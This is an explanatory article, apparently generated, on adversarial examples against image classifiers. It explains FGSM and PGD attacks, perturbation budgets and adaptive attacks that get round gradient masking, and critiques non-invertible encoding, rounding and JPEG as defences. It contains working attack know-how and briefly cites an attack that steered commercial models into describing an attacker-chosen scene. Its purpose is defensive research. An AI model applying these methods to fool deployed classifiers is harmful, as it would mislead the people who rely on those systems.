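# Input transformations as defences against adversarial examples: non-invertible encoding and reconstruction compared

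## Adversarial examples and two ways of transforming an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that give pictures labels such as "panda" or "stop sign". One way to protect a classifier is adversarial training, in which it is trained on attacked pictures. Another is input transformation, which processes every input before it reaches the classifier to try to destroy whatever the attacker added. Some transformations convert the picture into a code from which the original can't be recovered, while others try to reconstruct the clean picture and pass that to the classifier. How well either kind works depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

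### One altered picture

The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly. They moved its colour values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two photographs, but GoogLeNet labelled the second a gibbon. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

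The definition needs a human observer because an attacker who swapped in a photograph of a real gibbon would also change the model's label, and nobody would call that photograph an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires that the model's label changes, a human annotator's label stays the same, and the two inputs lie within a small distance of each other.

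Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of pixels in an image. Suppose the network's score for a label were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with $\epsilon = 0.007$ and an average weight size of 0.01, the score rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would change the score very little, because its positive and negative contributions tend to cancel.

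The argument assumes that real networks, although they are not weighted sums, behave enough like them. Its best support is that an attack derived from it works and needs little computation. The weakness also persists in newer networks. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, changed each value in an image by at most 16 of 255 brightness steps and got ten leading commercial models to describe a scene of the attacker's choosing in 77.1% of attempts on average.

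### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could paint over the whole picture, so every test fixes a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. Measuring "largest" takes a norm, and three are common. For a perturbation $\delta$ with entries $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ they are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0.$$

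An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value in an image, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate on a few. An $\ell_0$ budget limits how many values the attacker can change but not by how much, so it describes a sticker on a road sign better than it describes faint noise.

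*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses budgets that were already customary. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. A robustness score means little without its norm and budget, because the two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 to every value, or a change of half the brightness range to a single value.

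None of these norms measures very well whether two inputs look the same to a person. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly. Somebody disguising malware, for example, can change any number of bytes as long as the program still works. They argue for using norms anyway because a system that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

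### How an attacker finds the change

Training a network involves computing how its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number for how wrong the output is on input $x$ with true label $y$, varies with the weights $\theta$. The training program then nudges the weights to bring the loss down. An attacker runs the same machinery with the weights frozen and computes how the loss varies with the input instead. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of the entry gives the direction in which to push that value to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues pushes all of them at once, as far as the budget allows:

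$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

One gradient computation is enough to create an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method with $\epsilon = 0.25$ to drive one network to an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. That perturbation, about 64/255, would be very large for a photograph, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them.

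FGSM buys its speed at a price, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out: it does not look for the smallest change that would do. The gradient also describes the loss only close to $x$, and one long stride can land somewhere unhelpful. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

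$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ moves the point back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step leaves the budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget this just means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of where it started. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses came out tightly bunched. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

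PGD can still fail without warning if the user chooses a poor step size or loss. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is now the standard test suite. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two other attacks, one that searches for the smallest change that flips the label and one that queries the model and needs no gradients.

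### The defended classifier and its attackers

The defended system applies a transformation $g$ to an input $x$ and passes the result to a classifier $f$, which outputs $f(g(x))$. Its clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that it labels correctly. This can be lower than the accuracy of the classifier alone, since $g$ may discard information that $f$ needs. Its robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. The budget limits changes to $x$, because the attacker supplies the image and cannot edit $g(x)$ directly.

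Ideally, an input would count as robust only if $f(g(x+\delta)) = y$ for every $\delta$ within the budget, but in general nobody can check this for a network of useful size. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because they can miss adversarial examples that exist. This bound has often been loose. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 of the models, the drop was more than 10%.

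Testing an input transformation against an attacker who ignores $g$ can also make the defence look stronger than it is. This unaware attacker may know every weight in $f$, but designs the perturbation for $f$ alone rather than for the system in use, which applies $g$ first. An adaptive attacker knows $g$ and designs the perturbation to survive it.

A toy case shows how much the results of unaware and adaptive attacks can differ. Let $g$ replace each square of four neighbouring pixels with their average. The unaware attacker, following the gradient of $f$ alone, may arrive at a change of +8, −8, +8, −8 within a square, which averages to zero, so $g$ removes it. The adaptive attacker adds 8 to all four pixels, which raises the average by 8, so the perturbation reaches the classifier at full strength. The defence and the budget are the same in both tests, so the unaware attacker's failure shows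 only that the defence removes one particular pattern.

Attackers who know about $g$ can also fail even though adversarial examples still exist. If $g$ rounds its input, its output is constant except where it jumps, so the gradient of the whole system is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to search for adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. Attackers can get around it, for example by using a smooth approximation of the rounding when they compute gradients (BPDA) or, when $g$ is random, by averaging gradients over many draws (EOT). Running a standard attack through $g$ without such methods is therefore not a useful adaptive test.

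Carlini and colleagues consider evaluations against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". A defence that fails one is certainly broken, but passing one is little evidence that a defence works. They borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which the designer must assume that the attacker knows the method. The defender may keep small, replaceable secrets, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input, provided that the attacker knows their distribution.

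RobustBench is of limited use for comparing input transformations because it excludes many of them. Croce and colleagues leave out classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random steps, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each input, because AutoAttack is unreliable on them and such defences often only make gradient attacks harder. Anyone comparing the excluded transformations has to rely on individual studies, each with its own attack.

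### Codes and reconstructions

A non-invertible encoding gives the classifier a reduced or randomised code instead of a restored input. In *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016) call a transformation non-invertible if reversing it is computationally intractable or would leave a large error. One of their designs reduces the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit to 100 numbers, on which they train the classifier. This is meant to prevent an attacker who finds a damaging code from turning it back into an image to submit.

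Encodings vary in how hard they are to invert, and a usable one must be hard to invert while preserving enough of the data's distribution for the classifier to learn. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, also shrinks a digit to a short code, but Wang and colleagues reject it on its own because one matrix multiplication recovers a close approximation of the original. A hash function such as MD5 is practically impossible to invert, but *Learning Adversary-Resistant Deep Neural Networks* (2016) rules it out because hashing also scrambles the distribution of the data.

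A reconstruction defence returns an estimate of the clean input in its original format. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, built one using the fact that a few large frequency components account for most of a natural image. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, extended it from $\ell_0$ attackers to $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ ones. Their procedure treats the attacked image as a clean image plus noise, estimates the clean image's main frequency coefficients, converts these back into pixels and gives the result to the classifier. Reconstruction with a generative model, today usually a diffusion model (one trained to remove noise step by step), is commonly called purification.

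Reconstructions lose information, as non-invertible encodings do. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence by Bafna and colleagues that compresses each image to the top $k$ coefficients of its discrete cosine transform, then inverts the transform to get an approximate image. This discards the information in the other coefficients. Any transformation that removes a perturbation $\delta$ completely must send $x$ and $x + \delta$ to the same output, so it cannot be invertible.

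Encoding and reconstruction therefore differ in what the output is for and whether it returns to the original data format. A defence that gives the $k$ coefficients directly to a classifier trained on coefficients is an encoding. Converting the same coefficients back into pixels, as an estimate of the clean image, makes the defence a reconstruction, whose output contains the same information but can be given to an existing image classifier without retraining.

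JPEG compression is hard to place in either category. It rounds an image's cosine coefficients, more coarsely for those that carry fine detail, and decodes the rounded values into a viewable picture. The lost detail can't be recovered, and JPEG rounds attacked and clean images the same way, without a model of what the clean picture might have been. Its mechanism is therefore that of a lossy encoding, although its output is as readable as a reconstruction. Much the same is true of rounding pixel values or resizing an image at random.

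Besides robust accuracy, the choice between the two families depends on how much data the system must store, whether a person can read the result, and whether the original must be recovered from a badly corrupted input. A code of 100 numbers takes less room than 784 pixels, whereas a reconstruction is as large as the original and may need a big generative model to produce it. A reconstruction is legible, which helps if, for instance, a radiologist wants to check what the classifier received, but even a clear one may show something that was not in the original. Bafna and colleagues set out to recover an approximation of the original after an attacker has overwritten some of the pixels with arbitrary values. An encoding is not designed to do this, even when the classifier still gets the label right.

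## The mathematical argument for non-invertible encoding

A gradient attack works back from the classifier's output to the pixels. Wang and colleagues try to block this by giving the network only the code $z = g(x)$ of a picture $x$. An attacker who knows every weight can still run FGSM on the network, but that produces a harmful code, and the system accepts only pictures. Wang and colleagues argue that if nobody can turn the code back into a picture, the attacker has nothing to submit, even if the defender publishes every parameter. The later conference version, *Building Adversarial Defense with Non-invertible Data Transformations* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2019), uses the same framework.

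Wang and colleagues built an encoder for each of their two kinds of non-invertibility. The first is meant to leave a large reconstruction error, and the second is meant to be intractable to invert. Both also have to withstand adversarial examples made on another network, because an attacker can submit these as ordinary images without inverting the encoder.

### Why plain PCA would not do

Principal component analysis (PCA) encodes a picture $x$ as $z = W^\top x$, where the columns of the matrix $W$ are the top $q$ directions of variation. The approximate reconstruction is $\hat{x} = Wz$. On MNIST, 100 directions preserve more than 90% of the variance of the 784 pixel values, and the reconstructed digits look almost the same as the originals.

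Wang and colleagues used this to build an attack. They trained a network on PCA codes, computed adversarial codes for it, and multiplied those codes by $W$. The resulting digits were hard to tell from reconstructions of clean ones, and a plain network without PCA misclassified 66.0% of them. They therefore rejected PCA on its own as a defence.

Their objection to PCA is that a person can still read the recovered data. Non-invertible encoding deliberately makes data unreadable, unlike reconstruction defences, which are designed to keep it readable. If the argument for doing so fails, the defender has given up readable data without any benefit.

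### Two encoders

The designed linear mapping (DLM) adds to PCA something that is meant to spoil the inversion. Its matrix $C$ stacks some PCA directions, $B$, on top of a second block $A$ whose columns are highly correlated with one another. With one digit per row of $X$, the codes are

$$Y = XC^\top + \omega,$$

where $\omega$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a single digit written as a column this reads $z = Cx + \omega$. Each column of $A$ records how one pixel affects that part of the code. If two columns are nearly alike, brightening either pixel has nearly the same effect, and someone trying to recover the digit by regression can't tell which of the two was bright. The PCA rows are there so that the classifier still has something to work with.

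For the nonlinear encoder Wang and colleagues borrowed DrLIM, which Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, had designed to place similar inputs near each other in a small space. A convolutional network $G$ learns the map from pairs of pictures. Let $D = \|G(x_1) - G(x_2)\|_2$ be the distance between two codes, and let $t$ be 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar one. The training loss for the pair is

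$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-t)\,D^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,\max(0,\, m - D)^2.$$

Training pulls the codes of similar pairs together and pushes those of dissimilar pairs apart until they are at least $m$ apart. Wang and colleagues counted two digits as similar if they had the same label, and encoded each digit as 30 numbers. They hoped that the code of an attacked digit, which still looks like the original, would fall among the codes of clean digits of its class.

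### What the MNIST tests found

To test the encoders, Wang and colleagues used an undefended network to make adversarial digits, then ran the defended networks on them. A plain network misclassified 89.8% of such digits. The DLM codes had 100 numbers, and the share from PCA ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Defence | Error on clean digits | Error on adversarial digits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.1% | 25.1% |
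| DLM, noise 0.1, PCA share 25–95% | 2.3–2.7% | 27.4–35.9% |
| DLM, noise 0.3, PCA share 25–95% | 3.9–4.5% | 26.1–28.7% |
| DLM, noise 0.1, PCA share 5% | 31.0% | 52.1% |
| DLM, noise 0.3, PCA share 5% | 37.1% | 55.3% |
| DrLIM, five classes only | 3.8% | 13.8% |

On adversarial digits, DLM does worse than adversarial training in every setting, by 1 to 11 percentage points when the PCA share is at least 25% and by 27 to 30 points when it is 5%. DrLIM was tested on only five of the ten digit classes, which is an easier task. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time with five classes and 90% with ten, and an attack has fewer wrong labels to reach. The table doesn't show how much of DrLIM's large apparent advantage comes from the encoder and how much from dropping half the classes.

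A bigger problem is that these attackers did not know about the encoder, which can matter a great deal. In the same experiments, the adversarially trained network's error rose from 25.1% to 78.1% when Wang and colleagues crafted digits on that network itself. Their evaluation includes no matching attack on DLM or DrLIM, since by their argument such an attack could not exist. The table is therefore evidence only about borrowed adversarial examples, and the claim about attackers who know everything rests on the mathematics alone.

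### The gradient does not need an inverse

The mathematics has a gap near the start. To attack a classifier that uses DLM, an attacker wants to know how the loss $L$ changes with the pixels. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = C^\top\, \nabla_z L.$$

The noise does not depend on $x$, so it drops out of the derivative of $z$. $\nabla_x L$ is then the code-space gradient, which the attacker already has, multiplied by the transpose of $C$. Every matrix has a transpose, even if it has no inverse. An attacker can therefore use $\nabla_x L$ in FGSM or PGD to get an adversarial picture directly, without first choosing a harmful code and searching for a picture that produces it.

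PCA obscures the difference between inverting an encoding and passing gradients back through it. Its directions are perpendicular and of unit length, so the same matrix, $W$, rebuilds a picture from its code and carries gradients back to the pixels. When an experiment inverts PCA and finds an attack, readers may therefore conclude that inversion made the attack possible. In DLM the two matrices differ, and correlated columns can ruin the regression that rebuilds the picture without making $C^\top$ any less usable for carrying gradients.

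The same holds for DrLIM, with the derivative of $G$ in place of $C$. Because $G$ is a convolutional network, ordinary software can compute that derivative with the same backward pass used to train it. Some encoders do have steps without a useful derivative, such as rounding, and attackers then need a stand-in for it. But an encoder can lack an exact inverse and still have a useful derivative, as DLM does.

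For a linear classifier on top of a linear encoder, the exact condition for safety is known. Suppose that the classifier computes $u^\top z + b$ and decides by the sign, and let $m(x)$ be the margin, meaning how far the score is on the correct side of zero. As Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, no change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel can alter the decision if

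$$m(x) > \epsilon\, \|C^\top u\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The condition can't be loosened, because an attacker who moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its entry in $C^\top u$ lowers the margin by exactly the amount on the right. Whether $C$ has an inverse appears nowhere in it. An encoder helps if it makes $\|C^\top u\|_1$ small compared with the margin, and Steunou and colleagues get there by setting many entries of a PCA-like matrix to zero.

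### A nearby input is enough

Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who has a harmful code $z'$ and needs the picture that produced it, but a real attacker only needs some $x'$ within the perturbation budget of $x$ for which the classifier gets $g(x')$ wrong. Many codes usually work, the attacker already has a picture close to one that would succeed, and checking a candidate only requires running $g$ forwards, which the defender has made fast because every input goes through it.

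Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, solved a harder version of this problem. They treated a late layer of the image network CaffeNet as the code. Given a source picture and an unrelated guide picture, they searched for a picture whose code was as close as possible to the guide's, while keeping every pixel value within 10 brightness steps, out of 255, of the source's. Over 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered picture the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. The attack did not involve recovering the guide from its code, and the altered pictures showed no visible trace of the guide.

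CaffeNet's layer was not designed as a defence, so this does not prove that DrLIM would fail in the same way, but there is reason to expect it. A hash function would give an attacker no gradient to follow, because every small change to the input produces an unrelated code. However, it also scrambles the data too thoroughly for a network to learn from. DrLIM instead tries to keep similar pictures close together, and the smoothness that lets a classifier learn from the codes will also tend to help an attacker search through them.

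In learned networks, robustness and invertibility even seem to go together. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran a similar search on ResNet-50, another image network. With ordinary training, they could match a target's code while barely changing the source picture. With adversarial training, they could not come close until the allowed change was far larger than the one used in training. When they removed the limit, the search produced pictures that resembled the target, so a person could recover the main content from the robust network's code but not from the ordinary network's. This is a correlation in one family of networks, and recovering the main content is less than exact inversion. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) offers a way to reconcile the result with the idea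 that robust networks discard detail, since the code can retain information about the input that the classifier cannot use. Still, the correlation is the opposite of what one would expect if resistance to inversion caused robustness.

### How far the proofs of non-invertibility go

Even taken as claims about inversion alone, the two proofs establish less than Wang and colleagues need.

For DLM they rely on bounds from high-dimensional statistics. Let $p = 784$ be the number of pixels, $p_c = 100$ the length of the code and $s$ the number of pixels that are not black. They put the squared reconstruction error between

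$$\kappa_0\, \sigma^2\, \frac{s \log(p/s)}{p_c} \quad\text{and}\quad f(C)\, \frac{s \log p}{p_c},$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant and $f(C)$ grows as the columns of $C$ become more correlated. From the large upper bound they infer a large range for the error. But an upper bound only says that the error is no worse than some figure. Raising the figure weakens the guarantee for whoever is reconstructing the digit, and the actual error can stay where it was.

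The lower bound has a different weakness, which is that it describes only the worst case. The theorems come from Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over $\ell_q$-balls*. For any method, there is some sparse picture on which the expected error is at least that large, but that picture need not look like a digit. The upper bound also requires that $C$ map no picture with up to $2s$ non-black pixels to a code near zero unless the picture itself is near zero. (The theorem allows negative pixel values here because the condition concerns differences between pictures.) A matrix with 100 rows can't meet this condition once $2s$ exceeds 100, because any 101 of its columns are linearly dependent. Most MNIST digits have more than 50 non-black pixels, so for them the condition fails for every linear code of 100 numbers, including PCA.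 PCA still reconstructs readable digits because digits are far from the worst case.

An attacker can also invert much of DLM easily. The code contains the PCA block, so an attacker can ignore the correlated block and multiply only the PCA part by $B^\top$. That gives the ordinary PCA reconstruction plus some noise. With 95 PCA directions and $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise adds an expected squared error of $95 \times 0.1^2 = 0.95$, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is about the same as the error from turning one pixel from black to white, but spread over the whole picture. Wang and colleagues measured large errors when they inverted DLM, but they inverted it by fitting a linear regression. Appending $A$ can make that regression unstable, but it can't remove the information that $B$ puts in the code. Reducing the PCA share to 5% does remove it, but the network then misclassifies almost a third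 of clean digits.

The proof for DrLIM claims that inversion is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. Wang and colleagues replace the convolutional network by a matrix $M$, write $v$ for the difference between two pictures, and rewrite the training loss for a pair as

$$\min_{v,\,r}\; (1-t)\, v^\top M^\top M v + t\, r^2 \quad \text{subject to } r \ge 0,\;\; v^\top M^\top M v \ge (m-r)^2.$$

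The second constraint makes this a nonconvex quadratic problem. Because that class contains NP-hard problems, they conclude that inversion is NP-hard. This does not follow, because proving that a problem is NP-hard requires expressing a known NP-hard problem in terms of it. Membership in a broad class shows only that the problem is no harder than the hardest problems in that class. The lecture notes they cite, *Relaxations and Randomized Methods for Nonconvex QCQPs* (d'Aspremont and Boyd, 2003), state at the start that some special classes of nonconvex problems can be solved efficiently. Park and Boyd (2017) devote a section of *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* to tractable cases.

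For a single pair, one can solve the problem above by inspection. If the pictures are similar, $v = 0$ and $r = m$ bring the objective to zero. If they are dissimilar, $r = 0$ and any $v$ with $\|Mv\|_2 \ge m$ do the same. Pairs that share pictures could make the problem harder, but a solution would still only describe pictures that fit the training labels, which don't help an attacker. With a linear encoder, an attacker instead needs to find $x'$ with $Mx' = z'$ and no pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. This is a linear program, so it is solvable in polynomial time.

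Real DrLIM encoders are not linear, and Wang and colleagues call inverting a convolutional network "nearly impossible". However, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work that found early layers largely invertible, though deeper layers may well be harder to invert. Even a correct hardness proof would concern the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) prove that inverting a certain kind of multi-layer generative network is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time with high probability when the weights are random and each layer is larger than the last. Their method does not apply to DrLIM, because an encoder's layers shrink, but their results show that NP-hardness alone is a poor basis for security.

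### Two small examples

An encoding that can't be inverted can still be open to attack, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the code is their sum, $z = x_1 + x_2$. Nobody can recover the pixels from $z$, since 48 and 48 give the same code as 90 and 6. As with averaging 2×2 blocks of pixels, changes of $d$ and $-d$ cancel, but adding $d$ to both pixels moves the code by $2d$, the most that any change of at most $d$ per pixel can move it.

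Suppose that the classifier labels the pair "bright" when $z$ exceeds 100. Pixels of 48 and 48 give 96, so the label is "dark". Adding 3 to each gives 102 and changes the label to "bright". The attacker can find this direction from the gradient. Here $C$ is the row $(1, 1)$, so $C^\top$ turns any code gradient $h$ into $(h, h)$, and a gradient step changes both pixels by the same amount. For every linear encoder, gradients passed back through $C^\top$ are perpendicular to every change that $C$ ignores, so a gradient step includes no change that the encoder would remove.

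Rounding, which researchers have tested as a defence under the name of bit-depth reduction, maps a whole interval of brightness values to one level, so it removes some small changes but enlarges others. With 3 bits per value there are eight levels, about 36 grey levels apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of 8 disappears if the value is near the middle of an interval, but it can push a value within 8 of a boundary into the next interval. The boundaries are also about 36 apart, so the vulnerable values cover 16 out of every 36.4 grey levels. If pixel values are spread evenly, an attacker can move about 44% of them to a neighbouring level, and each of these changes of at most 8 becomes a jump of about 36.

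Half of those values can only flip upwards and half only downwards, so an attacker who needs each pixel to move in a particular direction can use about 22% of all values. A jump of 36.4 in 22% of the values averages 8 per value, exactly the size of the attacker's original change. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels, rounding therefore leaves the perturbation's average effect unchanged. It concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels and roughly doubles its Euclidean length, from 8 to 17 per value in root-mean-square terms.

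In *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) round each value up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the expected result equals the original value. This holds for every value, without assuming that values are evenly spread. The expected code of $x + \delta$ therefore differs from the expected code of $x$ by exactly $\delta$. Since the perturbation remains on average, any improvement in robustness from such an encoder has to come from the noise it adds or the way the network responds to that noise.

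Rounding works best on data that already sit on the rounding levels. Every clean value is then half a step from the nearest boundary, so rounding completely removes any smaller change. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) applies this to binary inputs, where rounding to 0 or 1 removes every change below 0.5. The rounded models kept exactly their clean accuracy under FGSM up to the largest reported budget, 0.3. MNIST digits come close to this condition because they are mostly black or white, but photographs do not. Using very few levels to widen the gaps damages photographs, and a two-level version in *Dithering Defense* (2026) destroyed the content along with the attack.

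### What discarding information does buy

A linear encoder removes whatever part of a perturbation lies in its null space, the set of changes that do not alter the code. This helps against noise and against attackers whose perturbations happen to fall there. How much it restricts an attacker who knows the encoder depends on the attacker's perturbation budget.

A projection that keeps $r = 100$ of $n = 784$ dimensions shrinks random noise to about $\sqrt{r/n}$, or 36%, of its original length. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget loses nothing, because the whole perturbation can go into the remaining dimensions. For an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, the longest change that can get through the projection measures between $\epsilon\sqrt{r}$ and $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, or between $10\epsilon$ and $28\epsilon$ here. The upper figure is what the attacker would have with no projection.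 *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses these bounds and searches for projections near the bottom of the range. An encoder's place in the range depends on which directions it keeps, not just on how many it discards. The two-pixel sum, for example, discards half of its dimensions but is still at the top of its range.

Experiments with PCA suggest that the benefit is modest. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposed training classifiers on a reduced number of PCA components, which lowered performance on clean data by 0.5 to 2%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) rebuilt that defence on MNIST and attacked 26 versions with full knowledge of each. The version that was hardest to fool used 25 components, and the attacker needed nearly three times as large a change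 as with all 784. Yet almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was harder to fool and more accurate. When the same study projected digits onto the leading components, mapped them back into images and trained a convolutional network on those, the projection made no difference. In *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), adding a PCA layer to adversarially trained networks lowered their accuracy on both clean and attacked digits. There is still little evidence beyond small image sets, and *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes the effect of such methods across classifiers and attacks as insufficiently explored.

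Ignoring part of the input also creates a vulnerability. The two-pixel code gives the same sum for 90 and 6 as for 6 and 90. If the right label depends on which pixel is brighter, no classifier working from the sum can get both right, and an attacker can change the true label without changing the classifier's output. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found the same failure in ordinary deep networks on MNIST and ImageNet. They could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing its hidden activations.

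## Tests of lossy and random encodings against unaware attackers

Discarding information does not stop an attacker who follows the gradient through the encoder, but it may still disrupt a perturbation computed without accounting for the encoder. Many early experiments on lossy and random encodings tested this easier case, in which the attacker is unaware of the encoder.

### Rounding and compression

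Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $b$ bits,

$$g(x) = \frac{\operatorname{round}\big((2^b - 1)\,x\big)}{2^b - 1}.$$

When brightness is rounded to 3 bits, for example, values of 100 and 108 on the 0–255 scale both become 109. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed this rounding because ordinary image files record brightness more finely than a classifier needs, and they suspected that the extra precision mainly helps attackers. Their reasoning applies to attackers who change many values slightly. Rounding does not undo an $\ell_0$ attack that turns a few pixels from black to white, because it leaves both black and white unchanged.

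JPEG compression rounds patterns instead of single pixels. The encoder separates brightness from colour and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. It then writes each block as a sum of 64 cosine patterns, which range from uniform grey to something like a fine checkerboard, and computes a coefficient $c_{uv}$ for each pattern. The main loss of information comes next, when the encoder rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size $Q_{uv}$:

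$$\hat{c}_{uv} = Q_{uv} \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{c_{uv}}{Q_{uv}}\right).$$

The step sizes come from a table and are generally larger for finer patterns. To produce a picture, the decoder adds up the patterns, weighted by the rounded coefficients.

At quality 75 out of 100, JPEG's usual table for brightness has a step of 8 for the uniform pattern and 50 for the finest one. An attacker who changes every pixel in a block by 2 can move any one coefficient by at most 16. Brightening the whole block by 2 raises the uniform coefficient by 16, which is two steps, so that change survives. The finest pattern's coefficient is usually near zero in a photograph. An attack on it leaves it below 25, so it rounds to zero and the change disappears.

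*The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes most of the benefit of compression to this loss of fine detail. In its tests against FGSM and iterated FGSM, JPEG2000 did better than JPEG, especially at high compression. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that JPEG often restored much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM perturbations, but not to larger ones.

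### Thermometer codes

Thermometer encoding also begins by rounding, but it changes the form in which the network receives each value. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, designed it in response to the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks behave almost linearly. They divide the brightness range into $l$ levels, numbered from 1, and write $q(x)$ for the level that contains $x$. The code for $x$ is then a string of $l$ digits, of which the $k$th is

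$$\tau_k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \ge q(x), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the example of one pixel with $l = 10$. A brightness of 0.72 lies in the eighth level, so its code is 0000000111. A brightness of 0.75 has the same code, so the network receives the same input for both. A brightness of 0.81 lies in the ninth level, and its code, 0000000011, differs in one digit. Two codes differ by one digit for each level that separates them, so the encoding preserves the order of brightness. The network has a separate weight for each digit, so its response can jump at any level instead of rising in proportion to brightness.

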